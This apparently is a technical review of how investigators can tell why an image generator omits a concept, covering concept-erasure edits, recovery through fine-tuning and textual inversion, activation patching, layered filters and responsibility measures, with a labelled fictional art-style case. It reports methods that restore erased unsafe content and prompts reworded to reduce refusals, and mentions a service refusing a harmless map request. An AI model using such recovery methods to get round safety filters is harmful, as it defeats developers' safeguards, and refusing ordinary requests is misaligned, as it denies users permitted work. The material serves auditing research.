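Zhu's samples also show why an investigator should confirm the suppression before testing for recovery. After UCE, 85.9% of pictures for the church prompt still showed a church. In Lu and colleagues' tests, an average of 4.4% of pictures still showed the object after UCE. That average covered ten objects, including churches, so the rate for churches could not have exceeded 44%. The two studies must have used different versions of the edit, settings or detectors.

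### Whether edits survive later fine-tuning

People often fine-tune an edited model for another purpose, such as a new art style. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning generally weakens earlier edits. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,220 anime-style pictures, using full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, or one of two lighter methods, LoRA and its variant DoRA.

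In one test of a Unified Concept Editing (UCE) edit that removed unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, people rated one picture generated for each of 50 prompts. The model's output filter blocked some of the pictures, which came back black.

| Model | Rated unsafe | Black | Unsafe or black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Edited | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 8 | 0 | 8 |
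| Edited, then LoRA | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The counts don't show whether full fine-tuning undoes most of the edit, because the filter hid 7 of the edited model's pictures and none of the fine-tuned model's. Visible unsafe pictures rise from 2 to 8 after fine-tuning, but the edited model may have produced anywhere from 2 to 9, since some of the hidden pictures may have been harmless. If all 7 were unsafe, fine-tuning made no real difference. Switching the filter off for the whole experiment would have avoided the problem.

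The LoRA result is more convincing because the total rises in both columns that include unsafe pictures. It also suggests a mechanism, since He and colleagues applied LoRA only to the text encoder, while UCE edits the denoiser to redirect particular encoded words. If fine-tuning changes how the encoder represents those words, they may no longer trigger the redirection. An umbrella could then return even though the edited weights are unchanged and the fine-tuning pictures contain no umbrellas.

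Other edits survived fine-tuning better than the paper's general conclusion suggests. He and colleagues tested an edit meant to balance the number of men and women in pictures of six professions, using a measure on which zero is perfect balance. The original model averaged 0.77 and the edited one 0.55. After fine-tuning, the averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.61. The researchers count any change as degradation, but their largest change, from 0.53 to 0.24 for teachers after LoRA fine-tuning, was an improvement by their own definition.

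Another test is to fine-tune the model on pictures of the missing concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) uses a few examples of each concept to restore what UCE and ESD had suppressed. As in the Sprigatito experiment, however, the model may have learned the concept from the examples. A better test would measure whether the edited model learns the concept faster than a comparable model that never trained on it.

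### Newer models and other kinds of safety training

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and some of the erasure methods don't transfer easily to newer designs. *EraseAnything++* (2026) explains that FLUX lacks the separate cross-attention layers that several older methods were designed to edit, and that adapting those methods can leave a concept only partly removed. *GEM* (2026) excluded STEREO from its comparison because the method or its existing code did not work with FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. A concept may therefore survive erasure in a newer model because the method doesn't suit that model's design.

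He and colleagues applied a UCE edit to FLUX.1 [schnell]. The number of unsafe pictures fell from 11 to 3 out of 50 with the edit and rose to 7 after fine-tuning. No black pictures complicated the count. The rise could easily be due to chance. Even if four pictures had become unsafe and none had become safe, a change at least that one-sided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time.

Xie and colleagues also tested newer video designs, including CogVideoX and Wan2.2. The search for a new word partly restored concepts after every erasure method they tested. Changing the weights gave the most protection, and changing only the input gave the least. Some concepts were absent from the first frames of a video but appeared later, so a test that checked only the first frames would miss them. As in the work on still pictures, they compared results with the original model, so a weak recovery is hard to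 interpret.

These experiments suppressed concepts through erasure edits, changes to the input or runtime steering, so their recovery rates can't be assumed to hold for a model trained with preference training or reinforcement learning. The signatures that returned in FLUX.1 [dev] after fine-tuning may be a closer comparison for such a model.

The ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty still produces the concept at a low rate, so ordinary sampling is a reasonable first test. At the 0.17% rate in the umbrella example, 1,500 pictures would include at least one umbrella about 92% of the time. If none appeared, the investigator could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate for that prompt was below about 0.2%. An umbrella that appeared would be easier to interpret than one recovered by textual inversion, because the test would have used only the ordinary prompt.

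## Measurements inside the network

Anyone who has an image generator's weights can record and change its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it generates a picture. An investigator can use these activations to look for the point in the network where the word "umbrella" stops affecting the picture.

Most of these methods need a reference model. The best reference for studying safety fine-tuning is the same generator just before the fine-tuning, which outsiders can use only if the developer has released it. Data filtering is harder to study this way because someone has to train the unfiltered reference separately. Two networks that start from different random weights can draw umbrellas equally well with entirely different final weights and activations, so an investigator learns almost nothing by subtracting their weights or copying activations between them.

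### Comparing weights

To compare weights, an investigator subtracts each matrix in the reference model from the matching matrix in the suppressed model. If every difference is zero and the product still leaves out umbrellas, the cause is outside these weights.

If some matrices differ, their location suggests how the developer changed the model. For example, UCE changes only the denoiser's key and value matrices, while full fine-tuning changes almost every matrix a little.

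Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, introduced an edit that is simple enough to work out backwards from the difference. It changes one matrix, W, in the first layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Let k be the vector that enters this matrix for "Van Gogh", and v the output that the original matrix gives for "painting". The edit chooses W to minimize

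‖Wk − v‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

The second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. With a single concept, the solution can be rearranged as

W − W_old = (v − W_old k)kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

Every row of this difference is a multiple of k. An investigator could therefore subtract the matrices, take the direction of any nonzero row, and check which word in a long list produces a vector in that direction. A close match with "umbrella" would be strong evidence that someone had targeted umbrellas.

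An edit that removes ten concepts at once mixes ten such directions, which are harder to separate. There is no similar shortcut for preference training and reinforcement learning, because they change many matrices through a long series of small updates. The largest changes may not have the largest effect on the pictures.

### Training a classifier on activations

A linear classifier, or probe, tests whether a layer's activations contain information about a concept. For an activation vector h, it computes

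P(umbrella) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function. The investigator runs the generator on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention an umbrella, records h at one layer, and fits w and b. The test then uses scenes that played no part in the fitting. With equal numbers of both kinds, an accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found nothing useful.

High accuracy may mean only that the word "umbrella" reached the layer, because the denoiser receives the encoded prompt. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) avoided this problem in a related test by taking activations from the prediction the denoiser makes without a prompt. However, a suppressed model's picture may contain no umbrella to detect, so the investigator would need to give both models the same partly noised photographs, some with umbrellas and some without.

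A probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't use. A network that processes pictures has to represent curves and edges, and a probe may recognize umbrellas from those alone. Cywiński and Deja could identify objects using an average of only 1.9 selected features per object, but the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing. A probe might therefore detect umbrellas even in a model that never trained on them.

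The investigator can test whether the network uses the information by removing the direction w from the activations and seeing whether umbrellas become rarer. If they don't, as happened with the "unsafe direction" that Friedrich and colleagues removed from encoded prompts, the network may be using the same information in another form.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation vector into a small number of features chosen from a large learned set. Cywiński and Deja trained theirs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

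z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖², the squared error between the original vector and its reconstruction from the few remaining features. One layer of the generator produces a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,280 numbers each. Each vector is one training example, so one picture supplies 12,800 examples over 50 denoising steps.

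Cywiński and Deja find the features for a concept by calculating each feature's share of the total activity in pictures with the concept and subtracting its share in other pictures. A feature that accounts for 4% of the activity in umbrella pictures and 0.1% elsewhere would score 0.039. Most features score close to zero.

SAeUron then suppresses a concept by multiplying its features by a negative number while the picture forms. After it removed an art style, a classifier failed to recognize that style in 96.8% of pictures and still recognized other styles in 98.7%. For objects, the figures were 84.2% and 90.1%. The method slows generation by about 10% and leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so comparing weights would not show whether a service had used it to suppress umbrellas.

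Shi and colleagues used an autoencoder to choose the patterns that restored bicycles and cats after UCE. They trained it only on the original model's activations, then used it to describe both models. For example, if a feature's response to "cat" exceeded its response to "dog" by 2.0 in the original model and by 0.3 after the edit, 15% of the gap remained. They built each pattern from features whose gaps were large in the original model and mostly gone after the edit.

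Results for art styles were mixed. Seurat's style returned in 94% of pictures after ESD-x, but Monet's returned in none after any of the six erasure methods. The original model produced a recognizable Monet in only 47% of pictures, so the detector or the model's limited ability to reproduce his style may explain part of that failure.

An inactive feature doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept. *SAEmnesia* (2025) criticizes SAeUron's kind of autoencoder because it can spread one concept over several features, so another feature may still represent the umbrella. A successful intervention also doesn't show that the autoencoder describes the network well. In one test, Shi and colleagues used a much worse autoencoder, which explained 47% of the variation in the activations instead of 78%, and the concept returned just as often. Their method only adds a fixed direction to the activations,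 so only that direction has to be useful.

### Copying activations and scoring the result

Causal tracing, also called activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. To apply it to a suppressed model, an investigator would:

1. Run the reference model on a prompt and save one layer's activations at every denoising step.
2. Run the suppressed model with the same prompt and starting noise.
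3. Run the suppressed model again, replacing that layer's activations with the saved ones.
4. Repeat this with many seeds and count the pictures that show the concept.

A restoration score then measures how much of the gap the copying closed:

restoration = (patched − suppressed) / (reference − suppressed)

Suppose umbrellas appear in 80% of the reference model's pictures, 5% of the suppressed model's, and 50% after one layer's activations are copied. The score is

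(50 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.6

With 100 pictures in each condition, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.75. The score becomes unstable when the two models have similar rates. If they drew umbrellas in 10% and 5% of pictures, one more umbrella per hundred patched pictures would change the score by 0.2.

A score of 0.6 shows that replacing this layer's activations was enough to close 60% of the gap for these prompts and these two models. The layer doesn't necessarily store 60% of the model's knowledge of umbrellas, because several layers may each restore the concept, and their scores can add up to more than 1. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) reports that several layers in Stable Diffusion 2.1 could independently restore an object.

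The copied activations may also contain the umbrella already. In the extreme case, copying the denoiser's final output at every step reproduces the reference model's picture and gives a score of 1, whatever the suppressed model has lost. In a less extreme case, Basu and colleagues (2023) added noise to the whole encoded prompt, and copying the activations of certain layers from a normal run still brought the picture close to the original. The copied activations must have supplied information that the noisy prompt no longer could.

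An investigator can also copy in the opposite direction, from the suppressed model into the reference model. If umbrellas then disappear, the change at that layer is enough to suppress them. This doesn't prove that the layer held the ability to draw umbrellas, since it may only have passed on the word.

### Where early studies located concepts

In 2023, Basu and colleagues used causal tracing on one Stable Diffusion model. They generated a picture normally, then generated another after adding noise to the vector for a key word such as "Van Gogh", so that the second picture no longer matched the prompt. Next they restored one layer at a time from the normal run and used CLIP to score how well each new picture matched the prompt.

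In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer restored the concept, and only at the last word of the concept's name. The denoiser had many such locations, which varied by attribute. Its first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, while a middle cross-attention layer mattered for actions.

In 2024, Basu and colleagues again found a single location in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL or DeepFloyd IF, two other open models with different text encoders. Tracing in the denoiser identified about 5% of the layers in SDXL but no strong location in DeepFloyd IF.

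In a later test, called LocoGen, a few neighbouring cross-attention layers received a prompt without the concept, such as "a painting", while the other layers still received "in the style of Van Gogh". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt for two layers was enough to remove a style. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three were enough for a style and five for an object.

The 2023 study generally found cross-attention layers unimportant, but the two results are compatible because a layer can be necessary for a concept without being enough to produce it. The 2023 study tested whether one layer was enough to bring the concept back while the rest of the network worked from a damaged prompt. LocoGen tested whether a few layers were necessary by withholding the concept from them while the rest still received it.

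### Layers that render text

Written words make a convenient test because software can read them from the picture. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention layers that determine which word appears on a sign. They generated a picture from a prompt containing one word, saved the keys and values that came from the text, and copied them into one layer of a run whose prompt contained a different word. The layers most effective at changing the written word contained less than 1% of each model's parameters.

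The table shows how closely the lettering matched each word, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column applies the restoration formula to the new word and uses the old word's score from before copying as the reference. This comparison is reasonable because both words came from the same list.

| Model | Layers changed | Match with old word | Match with new word | Restoration of new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
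| SDXL | 3 of 70 | 0.354 → 0.194 | 0.206 → 0.324 | 0.80 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 of 22 | 0.554 → 0.260 | 0.244 → 0.475 | 0.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 of 24 | 0.544 → 0.266 | 0.231 → 0.333 | 0.33 |

In Stable Diffusion 3, changing one layer nearly eliminated the old word, but the new word was poorly rendered. The layer clearly matters for lettering, but other layers must contribute too. An investigator who measured only the loss of the old word would overestimate how much this layer contributes on its own.

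In a later version of their work on offensive words in pictures, Kumar and colleagues used these locations to fine-tune only the layers that render text. They trained on pairs of pictures that differed only in the displayed word, then counted how many letters would have to change to turn the displayed text into the requested word. For offensive words in Stable Diffusion 3, this count rose by 3.63, compared with 0.49 when they fine-tuned all the attention layers that combine text and picture.

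Even this narrow edit caused unintended omissions. In a user study, recognition of offensive words fell from 79% to 27%, but recognition of harmless words also fell, from 83% to 55%. Safety training aimed at offensive words could therefore make a harmless shop sign unreadable.

An edit can work somewhere other than where the model stores the knowledge. Kumar and colleagues' earlier edit to the text encoder also suppressed offensive words without changing the layers that draw the letters, although the later version of their work reports that this edit was less effective. Conversely, Basu and colleagues found layers that controlled a concept in DeepFloyd, but editing those layers did not work well. They explain that DeepFloyd's encoder also stores important information in the words after the concept's name, which their edit did not change.

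### Transformer-based generators

Many newer image generators use a transformer, a stack of similar attention blocks, instead of the older U-Net design of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied three of them: PixArt-α with 28 blocks, FLUX with 57 and SANA with 10. For each block, they measured how much a word contributes to each position in the picture:

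contribution = ‖Σ over attention heads of (attention weight × value × output matrix)‖

They averaged this over positions, prompts and seeds, and selected the blocks with the highest totals. To check the selection, they gave those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" instead of "the Batman", and tested whether the concept disappeared.

The results varied by model and concept. SANA concentrated concepts in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In FLUX, replacing the prompt in the selected blocks removed famous people, places and copyrighted characters much more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, changing four blocks removed about 80% of the artists' styles, but removing Van Gogh's required changing around 12. Copying a single block could therefore give a low restoration score for Van Gogh even if the model draws his style well, so an investigator would need to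 copy several blocks together.

Zarei and colleagues also removed styles from PixArt-α by fine-tuning only five of its 28 blocks. This worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them and did less damage to other concepts. If a developer used this method, comparing weights would show changes in just those five blocks.

These measurements show where a word influences the picture, but not which blocks can draw the object once the word has had its effect. A block could have a large contribution from "umbrella" because it passes the word to later blocks, which then produce the shape.

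### When an intervention breaks the picture

Copying activations can push a model outside its normal range, because the rest of the network may never have received that combination of numbers. When Staniszewski and colleagues copied a new prompt into too many layers of SDXL, Japanese text appeared on a robot's chest in one picture and the fish vanished from another. An investigator could mistake an omission like the missing fish for evidence about the model's training.

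Switching off parts of the network carries a similar risk. In 2024, Basu and colleagues removed styles by disabling 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in selected layers. Disabling more neurons removed more of the style but also reduced picture quality, possibly because those neurons also help produce other things.

A control can show how much of a result comes from the disturbance alone. In the example with a restoration score of 0.6, the investigator could also copy the same layer from a reference run whose prompt doesn't mention an umbrella. If umbrellas appeared in 20% of those pictures, 15 of the 45 percentage points gained would not depend on the word "umbrella". The investigator should also check that the fruit stall and the cat are still there, since an umbrella in an otherwise ruined picture is weak evidence that the model can draw one normally.

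### Absent from the denoiser or not reached by the prompt

Suppose a fine-tuned generator never draws umbrellas from ordinary prompts. To show that its denoiser can still draw them, an investigator should repair only the path from the prompt to the image, without copying in anything that already contains an umbrella.

If fine-tuning changed the text encoder, the simplest repair is to give the denoiser the reference encoder's vectors. If umbrellas return, the denoiser can still draw them and the encoder change was suppressing them. If the encoder is unchanged, the investigator can restore the denoiser's original key and value matrices, which connect the prompt to the picture. After UCE, this restores the original model, because UCE changes only those matrices. After preference training, which may change much more of the network, the return of umbrellas would show that the other trained layers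 can still help produce them, but perhaps not on their own, because the restored value matrices also carry some information about what an umbrella looks like.

In another test, the investigator adds heavy noise to photographs of umbrellas and measures each model's error in predicting that noise without a prompt. Light noise would be less useful because any capable model could follow the visible outline. Suppose the average error is 0.100 for the reference model, 0.102 for the suppressed model and 0.115 for a model trained without umbrellas. The suppressed model would then have kept most of the reference model's advantage over the model trained without umbrellas. This comparison doesn't copy activations, so it also works for models trained separately, as long as they use the same noise levels and picture encoding and perform similarly on other objects.

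| Test | Present but not reached by the prompt | Absent from the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the reference encoder's vectors, if the encoder changed | Umbrellas return | Umbrellas stay missing |
| Restore the original key and value matrices | Umbrellas return | Umbrellas stay missing |
| Copy activations from the reference model | Copying early, text-related activations is enough | Only activations that already contain the shape work |
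| Measure error on noised umbrella photographs | Close to the reference model | Close to a model trained without umbrellas |

If unusual inputs bring back the missing content, that can support the first explanation. In tests by Lu and colleagues, for example, a UCE-edited model drew in Van Gogh's style again when it started from an image that the original model had denoised for only five steps.

It is harder to show that a denoiser has lost a concept, such as umbrellas, than to show that it still has it, because each failed repair may have missed the right layer or left something else blocking the concept. The evidence for a loss is stronger if the same repairs restore another concept that the same kind of training suppressed. Without that control, an investigator can't tell whether the denoiser has lost umbrellas or the repairs don't work in that model.

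## Combining the tests to attribute an omission

No single test separates all the possible causes, so an investigator has to run several and look for a cause that fits every result. The table lists the results to expect when each cause acts alone. "Bare generator" means the service's own weights and text encoder, run without a reviser, filters or steering. The recovery test uses textual inversion, and its control is something the model cannot have trained on.

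| Cause | Repeated requests | Status | Revised prompt | Original prompt on bare generator | Recovery test | Data search | Same results as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered out of the data | Nearly always missing | Normal | Keeps it | Missing | No better than control | In the raw data only | Rare from the start, except in the data search |
| Rare from the start | Missing or badly drawn | Normal | Keeps it | Missing or badly drawn | Little better than control | Few examples anywhere | Filtered out, except in the data search |
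| Suppressed by later training | Nearly always missing | Normal | Keeps it | Missing | Better than control | Plenty | Lost in the encoder, in every test |
| Lost in the text encoder | Nearly always missing | Normal | Keeps it | Missing | Better than control | Plenty | Suppressed by later training, in every test |
| Steered away at runtime | Nearly always missing | Normal | Keeps it | Returns | Not needed | Plenty | Suppressed, until the bare-generator test |
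| Rewritten | Varies with the wording | Normal | Lacks it | Returns | Not needed | Plenty | None |
| Input filter | Usually blocked every time | Early block | Often not returned | Returns | Not needed | Plenty | Refusal by a language model |
| Output filter | Often blocked only sometimes | Late block | May be returned | Returns | Not needed | Plenty | None, if the service reports the stage |
| Ordinary failure | Sometimes present | Normal | Keeps it | Sometimes present | Not needed | Any number | Mild suppression |

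Suppression and encoder loss give the same results because textual inversion replaces the name with a new vector, which can bring back the missing element whether the encoder failed to represent the name or later training taught the denoiser to ignore it. Telling them apart requires an extra test on the encoder. Suppression can also resemble data filtering. If later training destroyed the model's ability to draw something, the recovery test would fail and only the data search would point to the right cause.

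### A missing art style

Suppose a painter named Tilda Marrow is known for harbours in flat blocks of orange and teal with thick black outlines. A user asks an image service for "a fishing harbour at dawn in the style of Tilda Marrow" and gets a soft watercolour. The service has a web page and an API, and its developer has released the generator's weights. This example and its figures are fictional.

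The investigator first tests five other living painters who have about as many pictures online as Marrow. Two of them also use flat colours and outlines, and three do not. Volunteers who can't see the prompts recognize each painter's style in 26 to 33 of 40 pictures, so the service can imitate living painters and does not seem to refuse them as a group. The investigator includes the two similar painters because erasing one style can damage others. Lu and colleagues leave open whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove Edvard Munch. If volunteers had seldom recognized the two similar painters' styles either, the developer might have been targeting one of them instead of Marrow.

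The investigator then sends the Marrow prompt 100 times. The service blocks 12 requests and returns 88 pictures, none in her style. With 95% confidence, the style appears in fewer than about 3.4% of the pictures the service returns, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the omission.

The 12 blocks are harder to interpret. Draschner (2024), in *DALLE has surprising guardrails*, reports that DALL·E 3 blocked the prompt "dead cookies" about 40% of the time, and concludes that the service filtered pictures after drawing them. Such a filter would explain why only some attempts were blocked, but so would a reviser that worded the prompt differently each time. In the Marrow case, the API reported the stage of all 12 blocks as "input", which means the prompts were blocked before any pictures were drawn. If it had reported "output", the 12 withheld pictures might have been the only ones in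 her style.

The API also returns the revised prompt for each of the 88 pictures. In 80 of these prompts, the reviser has replaced Marrow's name with "a bold contemporary style". Real revisers make similar changes. In an example from Urman and colleagues, DALL·E 3 revised a request for an opposition politician in Australia to "a generic politician in Australia, with neutral features", dropping the word "opposition" and adding the Sydney Opera House and a koala. An investigator who searches revised prompts automatically should check their language, since GPT-Image returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in languages other than English.

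The other eight revised prompts still name Marrow, but their pictures don't show her style either. If the generator could draw her style as reliably as the least successful of the five comparison styles, which appeared in 65% of pictures, all eight pictures would lack it in only about one of every 4,400 sets of eight. The reviser therefore can't be the only cause.

Next, the investigator gives the original prompt to the bare generator, with the same settings as the service. Marrow's style appears in 3 of 200 pictures, while the other painters' styles appear about as often as before. The style is almost absent even without any runtime layer, so runtime steering isn't needed to explain the omission. The remaining possible causes are the training data, later training and the text encoder.

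For the recovery test, the investigator uses 20 of Marrow's paintings, with her permission, to search for a new word that makes the frozen model draw in her style. As a control, an art student invents three styles and paints 20 pictures in each. The model cannot have trained on these styles because the student invented them after the developer released the weights. The same search gives recognizable results in 62 of 100 pictures for Marrow's style, and in 14, 19 and 24 of 100 for the new styles.

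The control would be misleading if the student's styles were much harder to draw than Marrow's. To check this, the investigator could run the same search on an older model trained on neither Marrow's work nor the student's. If that model learned all four styles equally well, the difference in the released model would be better evidence that the released model had already learned Marrow's style.

Mathematical arguments can't replace the control. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that adding noise during generation gives an erased concept a nonzero chance of returning. But the proof assumes that the model has kept a trace of the concept, and the investigator is trying to find out whether it has.

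### Updating the odds

The recovery result can be expressed as a change in odds. Consider only two explanations: later training suppressed the style, or the model never learned it. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if suppressed) / P(result if never learned)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 2 in favour of suppression, a probability of 33%. Suppose too that a recovery rate this far above the control occurs in 80% of cases of suppression and in 20% of cases where the model never learned the style. The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability of suppression rises to 67%.

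An investigator who began with odds of 1 to 10 would end at 4 to 10, or 29%, and would still consider suppression the less likely explanation. The 80% and 20% are also guesses. Measuring them would take many models known either to have learned a style and lost it or never to have learned it.

Textual inversion and prompt search both look for an input that brings the concept back, so they will often succeed or fail together. Multiplying by another 4 after a prompt search would treat the two results as independent and count much of the same evidence twice.

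A data search provides different evidence. Suppose the developer publishes the list of pictures that remained after filtering, and 2,300 captions name Marrow. The investigator checks 100 of these pictures and finds that 91 are her work. The counts for the other five painters range from 1,500 to 4,000, so neither filtering nor rarity is a likely cause of the omission.

That leaves later training and the text encoder. Another open generator uses the same encoder and draws Marrow's style when a prompt names her, so the encoder must pass on enough information about the name. The best explanation is that the reviser usually deletes her name, and later training keeps the generator from drawing her style when the name remains. The tests don't show whether the developer intended the later training to have this effect.

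### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and look at the results. White-box access adds the weights and activations and permits fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access covers information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own tests. *Access Denied* (2025) also describes grey-box access, which reveals some of a system's inner workings. An API that returns revised prompts gives a little grey-box access.

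| Access | What the investigator could conclude about Marrow's style |
|---|---|
| Web interface | The service almost never returns it, although it returns comparable styles. The layer is unknown. |
| API with status and revised prompts | The reviser usually removes her name, and something else prevents the style when the name remains. |
| Weights as well | The generator omits the style without any runtime layer. The recovery test makes suppression or encoder loss more likely than a gap in the data. |
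| Weights and training data | The model trained on many of her pictures, so filtering and rarity are unlikely. After the encoder check, later training is the best explanation for the generator's failure. |

Each row includes the access above it. An investigator with only the weights would never discover the reviser and might blame later training for every omission in the service. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need black-box access at a minimum, partly because it lets them observe how the system behaves in practice. Weights can explain an omission in the service only if the service runs those same weights.

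### Several layers that each stop a request

In the Marrow case, switching off the reviser would change almost nothing, because the generator would still ignore her name. The reviser would wrongly appear to have no effect, as with the overlapping checks in Images 2.0. The same problem arises whenever several layers suppress the same thing.

Take a service with three layers. The input filter passes 20% of requests for a certain style. The generator, after later training, draws the style in 30% of the requests it receives, compared with 90% before that training. The output filter passes 10% of the pictures that show the style. The share of requests that succeed is

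0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.006, or 0.6%

| Layers removed | Requests that return the style |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Suppression in the weights | 1.8% |
| Input filter | 3% |
| Output filter | 6% |
| Input filter and suppression | 9% |
| Output filter and suppression | 18% |
| Both filters | 30% |
| All three | 90% |

The three layers together account for the whole drop from 90% to 0.6%, but removing any one of them still leaves at least 94% of requests without the style. An investigator who removed the layers only one at a time might think that each contributed little and look for a fourth cause.

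Counting how many layers would stop each of 1,000 requests helps show why. The count assumes that later training only removes the style, so the original model could have drawn every example that the suppressed model draws. The original model would have failed on 100 of the requests. Of the other 900, all three layers would stop 432, exactly two would stop 372, exactly one would stop 90, and the remaining 6 succeed. Removing a single layer can rescue only requests that no other layer would stop, and there are 90 of those.

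### Which layer was responsible

"Which layer is responsible?" can mean which layer acted first or which layer's removal would change the result. These questions have different answers in the example:

| Out of 1,000 requests | Input filter | Suppression in the weights | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests on which the style is first lost at this layer | 800 | 140 | 54 |
| Extra successes if this layer alone is removed | 24 | 12 | 54 |
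| Successes lost if this is the only layer | 720 | 600 | 810 |

The 140 requests in the first row include 20 on which the original generator would also have failed. The input filter acts first on 800 requests, but removing it would let only 24 succeed, since the generator or the output filter would stop nearly all the others. The output filter acts on only 54, but removing it would let all of them succeed because it is the last layer. The input filter is therefore usually the reason a particular request produced an error. If a developer can remove only one layer, removing the output filter would restore the style most often.

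The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes David Lewis's theory as the best known of those that explain causation by what would have happened otherwise. In a simple version, the input filter caused an omission only if the picture would have arrived without that filter. By this test, the input filter did not cause the omission if the output filter would have blocked the same picture, even though the input filter is what stopped the request. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before a backup can. In a related case, overdetermination, several causes, each sufficient, produce the effect together. Hitchcock (2007) calls none of the many attempts to deal with these two problems entirely satisfactory.

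Giving each layer a degree of responsibility avoids an all-or-nothing answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. In the 6–5 election, changing any one of the winner's votes would reverse the result, so each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, six votes would have to change, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Likewise, if three layers would each stop a request on its own, each has a degree of 1/3.

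Averaged over the 894 omissions that the layers cause in the example, the degrees are 0.40 for the output filter, 0.34 for the input filter and 0.26 for suppression in the weights. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) instead proposes the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here, each layer's share is the effect of removing it, averaged over every possible order of removal, and the shares are the same as the degrees above.

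The two methods can disagree when there is more than one way to restore the style. Suppose the style returns if the developer removes the output filter and also changes either the input filter or the reviser. Every successful combination includes the output filter, but Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of the three components a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The Shapley value gives the output filter 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, so an investigator who reports shares of responsibility has to name the method used.

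These measures also assume that the investigator knows which layers would have stopped the request. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) distinguishes responsibility from blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knows. In its example, only one marksman in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10. An investigator who sees only a generic error is similarly unsure which layer was responsible. Dividing the blame among the layers would describe that uncertainty, even if a single filter had caused the omission.

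### When layers fail on the same requests

Multiplying 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that a request that passes one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this assumption can matter. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

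Correlation can also change which layer appears to matter. Suppose both filters in the example detect the same signs, so the input filter passes every request that the output filter would pass. Their overall pass rates are still 20% and 10%, but the output filter would now pass half of the requests that get through the input filter. The share of successful requests rises from 0.6% to 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 3%. Although the input filter is the first to act on 80% of requests, removing it would leave the share at 3%, because the output filter would stop all of those requests too.

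OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0 give a partial test of whether its prompt and image checks are independent. If they were, both would have caught about 462 of the 685 violating pictures and both would have missed about 20. The actual numbers were 469 and 27, so the checks were close to independent on those pictures. They missed the same ones slightly more often than expected, but this may be chance. The result may not hold for other kinds of content, and it does not cover the generator's own tendency to avoid a concept.

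To avoid assuming that the layers act independently, an investigator can run the same prompts through every on–off combination of them. Three layers have eight combinations, as in the table of removals, and comparing the results would show which layers overlap. Usually only the developer can do this, because it requires being able to switch off every layer.

### Difficulties that all the methods share

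A block before generation leaves no evidence about the later layers. Refused requests returned no revised prompt, so the main analysis by Urman and colleagues covers only prompts that succeeded. The reviser may treat the most sensitive topics differently. The same problem affects harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. The refusal doesn't show whether the generator could have drawn the map.

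Rewording a blocked prompt changes the test. In *OVERT* (2025), a language model rewrote harmless prompts to make refusals less likely. Refusals fell somewhat, but the new prompts often lost the original meaning, and Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro still refused more than 40% of them. If a reworded Marrow prompt got through and produced a watercolour, the new wording might have caused the watercolour.

Services also change without notice, as Urman and colleagues found when xAI's API stopped returning revised prompts. In a long investigation, a change like this could be mistaken for a difference between two tests. Sending the same few prompts at the start and end of every session, including some for styles the service normally draws, would help detect it.

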